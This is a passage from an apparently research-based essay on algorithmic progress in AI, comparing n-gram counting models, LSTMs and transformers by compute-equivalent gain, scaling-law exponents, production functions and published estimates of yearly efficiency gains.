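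A programmer could also modify ELIZA to use more compute by having it generate every reply its script allows and choose the best, as a chess engine chooses among moves. But the script has only nine candidate replies for "what", and the program would need a way to score them. Chess programmers could write a passable scoring formula by counting pieces, but nobody has written one by hand for conversation that works nearly as well. A scoring rule learned from text would make ELIZA a different kind of program. Old programs that do learn from text, beginning with n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, are a much fairer comparison for GPT-3.

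## Word-count models and recurrent networks against transformers

Language models are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next, and researchers had built them for decades before GPT-3. Early models counted word sequences, and later ones used neural networks that read one word at a time. Counting models improve only with more text, and the older neural networks seem to fall further behind transformers as compute budgets grow.

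### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using the formula

P(next word) = count(last four words + next word) ÷ count(last four words)

If the phrase "sat down on the" occurs 200 times in the training text and "chair" follows it 50 times, the model gives "chair" a probability of 25%.

Most word sequences never occur in any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences of five words. A text of two trillion words contains at most two trillion of them, fewer than one in 100 billion. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are sensible, and the formula gives those a probability of zero too. N-gram programs therefore "back off". If they can't find a sequence of five words, they look for the last four, then the last three, and so on.

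Counting also treats every word as an unrelated symbol. A word-count model can see "the cat sat on the mat" any number of times and learn nothing about what follows "the kitten sat on the". Neural language models do a form of feature learning that a table of counts can't. They learn a list of numbers for each word, and words with similar uses end up with similar lists, so what a model learns about cats carries over to kittens.

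*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) showed early on that more text could nearly make up for a cruder algorithm. The Google team counted up to 300 billion different n-grams in up to two trillion tokens (the units that a language model reads, usually words or pieces of words). They also introduced Stupid Backoff, a crude way of backing off to shorter n-grams. As the training text grew, Stupid Backoff came close to the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method of sharing out probability among rare sequences. With more text, fewer sequences are rare, so careful guesses about them matter less.

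### Counting with unlimited context

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on n. The program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the training text and counts what follows it there. If the last 15 tokens occur in the training text but the last 16 do not, it uses the last 15.

No computer could store a table of all these sequences, because the five trillion tokens that Liu and colleagues indexed contain at least 2 × 10¹⁵ different ones. They sorted every position in the text by the tokens that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts words. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens, and gets the count from the distance between them.

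Sorting 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. At 10¹⁰ operations a second for each processor, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training a transformer with seven billion parameters on the same text would take around 6 × 10²², some 300,000 times as many. Counting therefore takes very little computing power, but there is nothing left to compute once it is done, so if the text stays the same, a counting model has a performance ceiling, as a support vector machine does.

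Word-count models predict better when they can match longer contexts. With 360 billion tokens of training text, Liu and colleagues' program gave the right next token more than half the probability in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When it could match at least 15 tokens of context, it was right more than 75% of the time, but the median match was only six tokens. They report that it was good at completing long words, common phrases and names, and poor at recalling facts.

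They also combined the counts with neural networks by taking a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. The table gives the perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty, on test text before and after. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The GPT-2 and Llama-2 figures aren't comparable with each other because the two families split text into tokens differently.

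| Neural network | Alone | With counts from 360 billion tokens | With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 22.9 | 13.6 | |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 14.6 | 9.9 | |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

With the larger set of counts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version without counts, which took more than five times as much compute to train. The smallest GPT-2 with counts also outperformed the largest without them, but that comparison is less fair because the counts came from the same collection as the test text and GPT-2's training data did not.

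More text helped slowly, with each doubling of the counted text bringing roughly the same improvement. A rough calculation suggests why. If about five continuations are plausible at each point, a text must be about five times as long to contain a match that is one token longer. Going from 360 billion tokens to five trillion would then lengthen the typical six-token match by fewer than two tokens. GPT-3 could use about 2,000 tokens of context, and no amount of text would let a counting model match a new passage of that length.

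Some of the gain probably came from passages that had near-copies in the counted text. On Wikipedia articles written after that text was collected, the simple average improved Llama-2 by at most 6%, although a more elaborate weighting raised this to as much as 20%. Liu and colleagues also warn that the combination may make a model worse at generating text, because the counts sometimes lead it to irrelevant tokens and the text then drifts off topic. On its own, a counting model would have the same trouble as ELIZA with the sum of 48 and 76, because it could give the answer only if the counted text already contained the sum in nearly the same words.

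### How an LSTM and a transformer read

Yudkowsky's first test was about neural networks. He read Cotra's assumptions as implying that 2017 methods without the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. The leading such method was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network, meaning it reads text one token at a time and carries a memory from each token to the next.

The memory is a fixed number of cells, each of which holds one number. At every token, the network updates each cell by

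new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The candidate is what the current token would add to the memory. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the token and its previous output. f controls how much of the old value it keeps, and i controls how much of the candidate it adds. If f is 0.9 at every step, 35% of the original value is left after 10 tokens and only 0.5% after 50. If f is 0.99, 61% is left after 50. An LSTM can therefore learn to keep information for a long time. But it has a fixed number of cells, and it has to select what to keep before it processes the later text that determines what is useful.

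A transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and looks up what it needs, through a mechanism called attention:

1. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, which gives each of those tokens a score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Three earlier tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0 get weights in the proportions e² to 1 to 1, or 79%, 11% and 11%.
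4. It averages the values using these weights and passes the result on to the next layer.

A transformer can give a token a thousand places back as much weight as the one just before. But each layer has to compare every pair of tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,024 tokens has about half a million pairs. For networks as wide as GPT-2, however, these comparisons are only a small part of the total arithmetic.

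During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once, whereas an LSTM has to process them one at a time. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations in parallel, so an LSTM uses them less efficiently. FLOP counts don't reflect this difference, so a comparison by FLOP favors the LSTM more than a comparison by training time would.

### Measured gaps between the two

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later tokens. This is consistent with memory being the LSTM's weakness, because a network has little to remember at the start of a passage. The experiment didn't compare the networks at equal compute,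 so it doesn't give a value for the compute-equivalent gain f(C).

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much compute LSTMs and modern transformers needed to reach the same loss. They trained single-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They used the same tokens of web text for both kinds and tuned the size of the training steps separately for each.

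Models are trained to reduce loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict exactly what a writer will say next. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this irreducible part at 1.9 for their text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

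The other improvements they tested were small. Starting from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed. The older activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, the older method of encoding each token's position by 1.44, and the older arrangement of the normalisation by 1.87. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps made a difference of less than 5%.

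The combined gains were smaller than the separate ones implied. Multiplying the separate factors suggests that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as one built to the 2017 recipe, but the measured figure was 1.33. In the comparison with the LSTM, the measured figure was 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a component works best with others from its own time, so an old one does unusually badly in a modern network. At this small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reported separate experiments with small transformers, in which improvements that work at every scale gave a combined gain of up to a factor of 3.5.

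### Why the gap grows

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to the best results of each kind of network. Above the irreducible 1.9, the loss was

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- transformer built to the 2017 recipe: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where C is training compute in FLOP. The exponents matter more than the other numbers at large budgets. They are nearly the same for the two transformers, so the improvements made after 2017 act like a constant multiple of compute. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller.

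A difference in exponents makes the compute-equivalent gain grow. Let the old method's loss be a × C^(−α) and the new method's b × C^(−β), with β larger than α. By definition, the new method reaches the old one's loss with compute C ÷ f(C), so

b × (C ÷ f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a ÷ b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The first factor is constant, and the second grows with C whenever β is larger than α. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.06, the exponent 1 − α/β is one sixth, so a million times more compute multiplies f by ten. With the measured values of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, 1 − α/β is 0.28, and the same increase in compute multiplies f by almost 50.

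In these formulas, C is the old method's compute. Forecasters more often know the new method's compute and want to know how much the old method would need. The factor f grows with the new method's compute to the power β/α − 1, which is slightly faster than it grows with C. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, a millionfold increase in the new method's compute raises f about sixteenfold.

The fitted curves also cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be more efficient. This is outside the range of the experiments, but Sanderson and colleagues mention earlier work that also found LSTMs more efficient at small scales. If so, a researcher with little enough computing power would have had good reason to reject the transformer.

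### The factor for GPT-2

The same curves give a rough answer to Yudkowsky's test. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2's size, on an extended version of GPT-2's training text. Their standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a standard run of the largest network takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which should be close enough to GPT-2's training compute.

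With that much compute, the curve for the 2017 recipe gives a loss of about 1.0 above the irreducible part. For the LSTM to reach the same loss, C has to satisfy

39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 1.0

The solution is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 600 times what the transformer used. If GPT-2 counts as a modern transformer instead, the factor is about 1,400. GPT-2 had some of the later improvements, so the factor should be between the two, but closer to 600.

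Yudkowsky's multiple was 2, so the backtest fails here by a wide margin. The slope of the LSTM's curve is uncertain, and small changes in it have large effects over an extrapolation this long. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the factor of 600 would become roughly 160 or 3,200. But even the gap of 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured between their smallest networks is well above 2.

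Yet the LSTM, unlike a purely count-based model, does seem able to match GPT-2. It would need 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is only a little more than twice what GPT-3 took and less than a tenth of what developers had used for single training runs by 2024. Kosoy's "not-crazy" advantage might well be enough.

Her stricter condition, which she set for image classifiers, was that the training data stay the same. An LSTM would not meet it. Gundlach and colleagues trained their networks on 40 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 7 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train an LSTM with about 54 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as much text as Kaplan and colleagues had. The LSTM could be trained repeatedly on the smaller text, but repeated passes usually help less and less.

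GPT-3 would be harder to match. Its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At that scale, the curves imply that the LSTM would need about 4,000 times as much compute, or around 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and some 90 trillion tokens. These figures extrapolate a trend by many orders of magnitude and could be badly wrong, but they show how fast the requirement rises. Training compute grew about 260-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, while the compute the LSTM would need to match them grows roughly 1,700-fold.

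### Other estimates

Other researchers have also estimated how much compute the transformer saved, mostly with a single number.

| Estimate | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 61 | Translation, against a network from 2014 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | Translation, from published training costs |
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | A formula fitted to 231 language models |
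| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9, 29 and 77 | Experiments at two loss levels and an extrapolation to 2017 budgets |

The translation figures seem to support the extrapolation to 77, but only loosely. Sanderson and colleagues took them from the paper that introduced the transformer. In that paper, a small transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a larger one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ performed similarly to one that used 1.2 × 10²¹. The older system in the second comparison was a group of convolutional networks whose predictions were combined, which takes much more compute for a little more accuracy, so the factor of 50 is weak evidence about LSTMs.

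*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer's advantage is equivalent to about seven times as much compute. Ho and colleagues collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. The equivalent compute factor hardly grows with budget, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold estimate, but that is Hernandez and Brown's figure for translation, which Ho and colleagues were only quoting.

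The formula gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, which more or less rules out a growing gap from the start. That may explain why this result seems to contradict the 600-fold estimate for GPT-2. If a transformer gains more from being large than an LSTM does, the formula can only attribute the gain to size. Ho and colleagues attribute 87% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to GPT-2 to larger networks and more text, and the rest to better algorithms. Xu would probably have approved of that division, but it doesn't show that a larger LSTM would have improved as much. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with exponents that change over time, and these fitted the data almost equally well. They add that they didn't control for context length, and that tests on more than 1,000 tokens might favour the transformer more.

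Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence on this point than a fit to results from about 200 papers. In the published results, the LSTMs are mostly old and small and the transformers mostly new and large, so the effects of design and scale are hard to separate.

### How far the experiments can carry the conclusion

All the large factors come from very small networks. The largest LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for GPT-2 extends the LSTM curve by almost seven orders of magnitude. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 200, and a loss of 4.4 to about 80, while the curves give a perplexity near 18 for a model of GPT-2's size. Neither kind of network wrote anything like coherent paragraphs at the measured losses.

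The recurrent networks were smaller than their parameter counts suggest. The largest LSTM had 384 cells and a table that stored 384 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. That table took up 19.3 million of the network's 20.5 million parameters, which left only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters were outside the table.

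*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses single-layer LSTMs because two-layer ones did worse at the sizes it tested. That may not hold at larger sizes. A single-layer LSTM with 54 billion parameters would have more than 80,000 cells, and there is no reason to think this is the best design. If deeper LSTMs overtake shallow ones at some larger size, the best LSTM's curve would be steeper than the measured one, and the gap with transformers would be smaller.

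The networks read passages of only 128 tokens, which helps the LSTM because Kaplan and colleagues found it weakest on long texts. But training traced each of the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128. This may have kept the LSTM from learning to use its memory over longer stretches of text.

Tuning is probably the largest remaining uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took years to work out how to scale transformers well, and they found very little comparable work on LSTMs. There might be a better way to scale LSTMs that nobody has looked for. Better tuning has already changed the comparison between optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, was much worse than newer ones for transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed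 the gap with better settings. When Gundlach and colleagues tried those settings, the newer optimiser was 1.67 times as efficient, and the difference didn't grow with scale.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be informative. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that a transformer with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens can reproduce the scaling laws found earlier for language. The short passages and small networks are therefore less of a concern for the transformer's curve. But the estimate for GPT-2 depends more on the LSTM's curve, which this result does not test.

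The evidence for a growing gap is fairly good within the measured range, where the gap rises from 7.9 to 29. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens. The factor of 600 should be read as "hundreds, perhaps thousands", and it could fall a lot if somebody worked out how to scale LSTMs properly. It would have to fall by a factor of 300 for the backtest to hold.

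### Newer recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have come back in a different form. In 2024 a group led by Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM in the 1990s, introduced xLSTM. One of its two kinds of memory replaces the single numbers in the cells with a table. For each token, the network writes a key and a value into the table, and later retrieves values by comparing a query with the keys. The table's size is fixed, so the computation per token doesn't rise with the length of the text. The network can also process many tokens at once during training, which an ordinary LSTM can't do.

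In a 2025 scaling study, the group trained xLSTMs and transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times larger than the networks in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. For the same compute, the xLSTMs reached a slightly lower loss, and their advantage grew with context length. The group was testing its own design, so independent results would be stronger evidence. Other developers also use recurrence. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, has a recurrent design in three quarters of its layers and attention in the rest.

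If these results hold up, reading a text one token at a time into a fixed-size memory did not cause the LSTM to scale badly. The more likely causes are how much its memory could hold, how the network retrieved information from it, and how hard the network was to train at large sizes. Kaplan and colleagues' result on later tokens is consistent with all three.

xLSTM is not an old method in the sense of Yudkowsky's test, which allowed nothing newer than 2017. Its keys, values and queries work much as they do in a transformer, and it stacks its layers with the shortcuts and normalisation that made deep transformers trainable. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason, since they wanted a baseline from before the transformer. A 1990s LSTM with a thousand times more compute would still be a 1990s LSTM, and it took researchers until 2024 to find the changes that made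 the design competitive again.

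## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the old methods with the ones that replaced them. The factor is the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more compute the old method needs to get the same result.

| Old method | New method | What held the old one back | Factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 (chess) | Stockfish 13 | Evaluation | 32, measured | Growing factor |
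| Crazy Stone (Go) | AlphaGo | Evaluation | 800 to 600,000 or more, estimated | Probably a growing factor |
| Linear SVMs on hand-designed features | AlexNet | Features, and so labour | None known | Ceiling |
| Kernels built from neural networks | The matching networks | Features | None known | Ceiling with fixed data |
| Plain digit networks | Best digit readers of 2010 | Compute | About 40, from a graphics card | Caught up at the one level tested |
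| AlexNet | EfficientNet and later networks | Compute, then data | 44 at AlexNet's accuracy | Growing factor, then a ceiling with fixed data |
| ELIZA | GPT-3 | Labour | None | Compute is hardly an input |
| Word-count models | Transformers | Text | None known | Ceiling with fixed text |
| LSTM | Modern transformer | Memory, or training at large sizes | 8 to 29, measured | Growing factor |
| Transformer of 2017 | Modern transformer | Very little | 1.3, measured | Constant factor |

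Only the last row clearly shows the constant factor that the simple form A × C requires, and it compares two transformers. In the other rows, the result depends on whether extra compute can compensate for the part that limits the method. A chess engine with a crude evaluation can search until a bad move loses a piece, which partly makes up for the evaluation, though each further gain takes more compute. An LSTM can use extra compute to run more memory cells. A support vector machine has no similar way to use it once it has solved its equations.

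Several of the ceilings also depend on holding the data fixed. If the number of training pictures grows with compute, a kernel built from a network keeps improving, though it needs a growing multiple of the modern system's compute to match it. A forecaster who expects data and compute to grow together will therefore predict fewer ceilings than Kosoy's test implies.

How large the gap between two systems looks also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates. It proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of games won, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. Suppose a program of strength s beats an opponent of strength h with probability s ÷ (s + h). Against a human of strength 1,000, a program of strength one million wins 99.9% of its games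 and a program of strength one billion wins 99.9999%. The human would hardly notice the difference, even though the two programs are 1,200 Elo points apart.

The proof assumes that both developers' performance improves with compute along the same curve. This may be true of developers with different budgets if they share their algorithms. AlexNet and its successors follow different curves, so an old network whose accuracy levels off at 86% stays behind a newer one at 90%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%.

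### Where old and new methods perform alike

Xu expected old and new algorithms to perform similarly on small budgets, within a factor of about ten in compute, and new ones to keep improving over a much larger range of compute.

The language models fit the part about small budgets best. The smallest LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as transformers, and the fitted curves suggest that LSTMs would win at still smaller sizes. Some kernels beat a network of the same design when both had few training pictures. Karpathy's miniature vision transformer did worse than the 1989 convolutional network of the same size. Chess fits less well, because Fritz needed about 50 times as much compute as Stockfish 8 even to play at the level of 1995.

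The 2012 image contest and Go are harder to reconcile with Xu's view. NEC's support vector machines made far more errors than AlexNet with a broadly similar amount of arithmetic. Xu could reply that the older system was already past the range of compute where it works well, and that the two methods would have performed alike with much less compute. Nobody seems to have run that comparison. AlphaGo's lead on a single machine was also far larger than a factor of ten, although its training had used a great deal of compute.

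ELIZA fails to fit for the opposite reason. It used about 10,000 operations per reply. A language model limited to that many operations for a 20-word reply could have only 250 parameters, too few to store a useful vocabulary. With so little computing power, hand-written rules were far better than neural networks, and a researcher in 1966 was right to prefer them.

The second part of Xu's account holds up well, since nearly every new method in the table keeps improving at amounts of compute where the old one has slowed or stopped. The evidence for a smooth upper edge is more mixed. The best chess engines stayed close to a straight line for six decades. In image classification, AlexNet cut the winning error by more than a third in one year, with no jump in compute that could explain it, and AlphaGo's arrival was similarly abrupt. Kosoy had doubted that one smooth relation would persist across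 very different algorithms, and it did not persist in image classification or Go.

### What a production function can survive

In the simple form, doubling A always makes up for halving C. Economists have other forms in which one input replaces another less easily.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use one of the most common, the Cobb–Douglas function:

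Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing hardware, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A covers everything else. American research organisations pay their employees about 80% of the value the organisations add, and in a competitive economy that share should equal the exponent on labour. The exponents were not chosen to fit the history of AI.

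With these exponents, doubling the hardware raises output by 15%, and doubling the researchers raises it by 74%. Replacing half the researchers would take 16 times as much hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, output doubles every decade, because five doublings of hardware multiply output by 2^(5 × 0.2) = 2. Papers and patents grew at about that rate. Chess ratings and machine learning benchmarks rose faster, which Douglas and Verstyuk attribute partly to AI's growing share of all computing. As evidence, they note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

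This function can survive all three of Kosoy's tests because it describes research, in which people are free to replace their methods. It doesn't predict how Fritz or ELIZA would perform on a faster computer. Shulman argued for a production function of this kind, with compute, labour and time as inputs. However, a forecaster can't use it to determine whether the next method exists or what that method will need.

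Inputs can also be bottlenecks for each other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts have an efficiency of 2, A is 1. Making one part a thousand times more efficient raises A to just under 2, and no further improvement to that part can raise it past 2. Replacing A₁ and A₂ with compute and data would give a function with a performance ceiling determined by the data. A forecaster could describe support vector machines this way, but only after working out which input was the bottleneck.

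In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms need compute to be of any use:

capability = min(A, C) × C

While C is larger than A, a better algorithm raises capability in proportion, as in the simple form. Once A has overtaken C, further improvements do nothing until somebody adds compute. Suppose an old algorithm has A = 100 and a new one has A = 10,000:

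| Compute of the new method | Its capability | Compute the old method needs to match it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 million | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 10 million | 100 |

In the formula, the two methods perform identically on small computing budgets, as Xu supposed, and the gap between them then grows with scale until it settles at a constant factor. This roughly matches the LSTM's record so far, although nobody knows whether the LSTM's gap ever stops growing. The formula has no ceiling, so it still doesn't cover ELIZA or a support vector machine with fixed data.

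Cunningham and colleagues write that the LSTM experiments "show conclusively" that the simple form is wrong. That claim is too strong, because the experiments used very small networks. Anson Ho, who surveyed the subject for Epoch AI in February 2026, found the experiments persuasive but did not want to rely too heavily on one paper.

Researchers can measure how capability responds to compute by training models of different sizes. In the simple form, capability responds the same way to better algorithms, so that measurement covers both. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this in their calculations. In the extreme form, when C is below A, 1% more compute raises capability by about 2%, but a 1% better algorithm doesn't raise it at all.

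### Algorithms that suit the available hardware

If newer algorithms work best at large scale, that may be because researchers had large computers when they looked for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this alternative reading of the LSTM results. They imagine a world in which people already know how to build superintelligence but can't afford the compute. They think the real world is different partly because people have little incentive to look for an algorithm that no existing computer can run, and no way to check that it works.

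Chess partly supports this, since developers tune their engines for current machines. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, is another example. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, recounts that researchers first tested it in 2019 on models so small that memory hardly mattered, and its benefits were not obvious. Developers adopted it when models became too large for their hardware.

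If compute stopped growing, researchers might find algorithms that make better use of limited compute, as university groups already try to do. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that American export controls cut off from the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips to train a Llama model from the same period. The two companies used different training data, so better algorithms may not explain the whole difference. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important techniques work best at large scale.

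Researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to discover such methods. Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs, more than most independent researchers have ever had. Ho's survey quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

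This partly answers Kosoy's doubt about a smooth curve. Researchers tend to fit their methods to the hardware, so there may be few long gaps. But a suitable algorithm for the next level of hardware may not exist, or people may not find it soon. Graphics cards became easy to program in 2007, but AlexNet, which used them to classify images, came five years later.

The question of what a unit of 2020 compute means has a clear answer in some cases and none in others. An LSTM might need around 10²⁷ FLOP to match GPT-3, an uncertain but meaningful number. But no amount of compute seems to be enough for a support vector machine to match the best current image classifiers on the same pictures.

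### Why the split depends on the baseline

When a factor grows with scale, the share of progress that came from algorithms has no single value. For example, suppose that in the extreme form above, compute rises from 50 to 10,000 while A rises from 100 to 10,000. Capability then rises from 2,500 to 100 million, a 40,000-fold increase.

- If the better algorithm comes first, it adds nothing at the old compute level, and hardware gets credit for the whole 40,000.
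- If the hardware comes first, it raises capability 400-fold, and the better algorithm then adds a factor of 100.

Christiano's two readings of the chess record differ for much the same reason. He took 1995 playing strength as the target in one and 2015 playing strength in the other.

In a more extreme case, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers trained with more compute each year. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

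The growth comes from the difference between the scaling exponents. On the fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer, the gap grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the gap would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7-fold a year, close to the reported 63% growth. Measured efficiency can therefore rise even if nobody discovers anything during those years. A forecaster who extrapolated that trend would be predicting improvements over the LSTM, which nobody plans to use.

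Gundlach and colleagues also estimate where the progress up to 2023 came from. At that year's compute, they put the total gain over an LSTM at 3,360-fold:

- The switch to the early transformer contributed a factor of 352.
- A better division of compute between network size and training data contributed 3.7. Developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text, an error that costs more at larger scale.
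- Everything else they included contributed 2.6.

On a small budget of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms might be only 20-fold over the decade, less than the improvement in hardware. A university group would therefore have seen much slower algorithmic progress than a company with a large data centre, even if both used the same methods.

Josephson divides advances along similar lines. A compute-independent advance helps small models and keeps helping as they grow. His example is layer normalisation, which sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still used today. A compute-dependent advance gives little benefit, or even does harm, with little compute, and becomes worthwhile only with a lot of it. He puts multi-query attention and the transformer in this group.

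Josephson estimates that multi-query attention saves no training compute. It is useful because it frees memory when a large model runs. A measure of training FLOP saved therefore doesn't capture its benefit at all, although many developers thought it worth adopting.

He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of theirs, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. Both results rest mainly on the transformer, and nearly every compute-dependent advance that Josephson's team found was the transformer or something derived from it. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because one change of architecture is a small sample for predicting the next.

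### Estimates of yearly progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Recent estimates range from about 2 to 20, partly because they measure different things.

One difficulty is finding a measure of capability that lasts. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and Kosoy had asked in the 2021 thread whether anything like an Elo rating existed for real-world ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built something close to one. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

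score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and a sets how sharply scores rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 get places on one scale even where they took different tests. The scale covers only language models, so it can't place ELIZA or a chess engine.

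Ho's survey for Epoch AI compares that estimate with others, including two from 2025, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, except Ho's own, which is an 80% interval.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Selected changes since the LSTM, extrapolated to each year's compute |
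| Cunningham and colleagues | About 2.5 | Cost of reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Predicting text, from a formula fitted to published results |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 (2 to 40) | Mostly pre-training, from a statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (2 to 50) | Capability across many benchmarks |
| Scher | 16 | Compute needed for fixed capability levels |
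| Ho's best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including work after pre-training |

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Developers publish little about how much compute these later stages use, so most estimates cover them poorly. Cunningham and colleagues' figure is the yearly equivalent of a 700-fold reduction over seven years. It is based on a target that is very low by present standards, which may be one reason it is among the smaller estimates.

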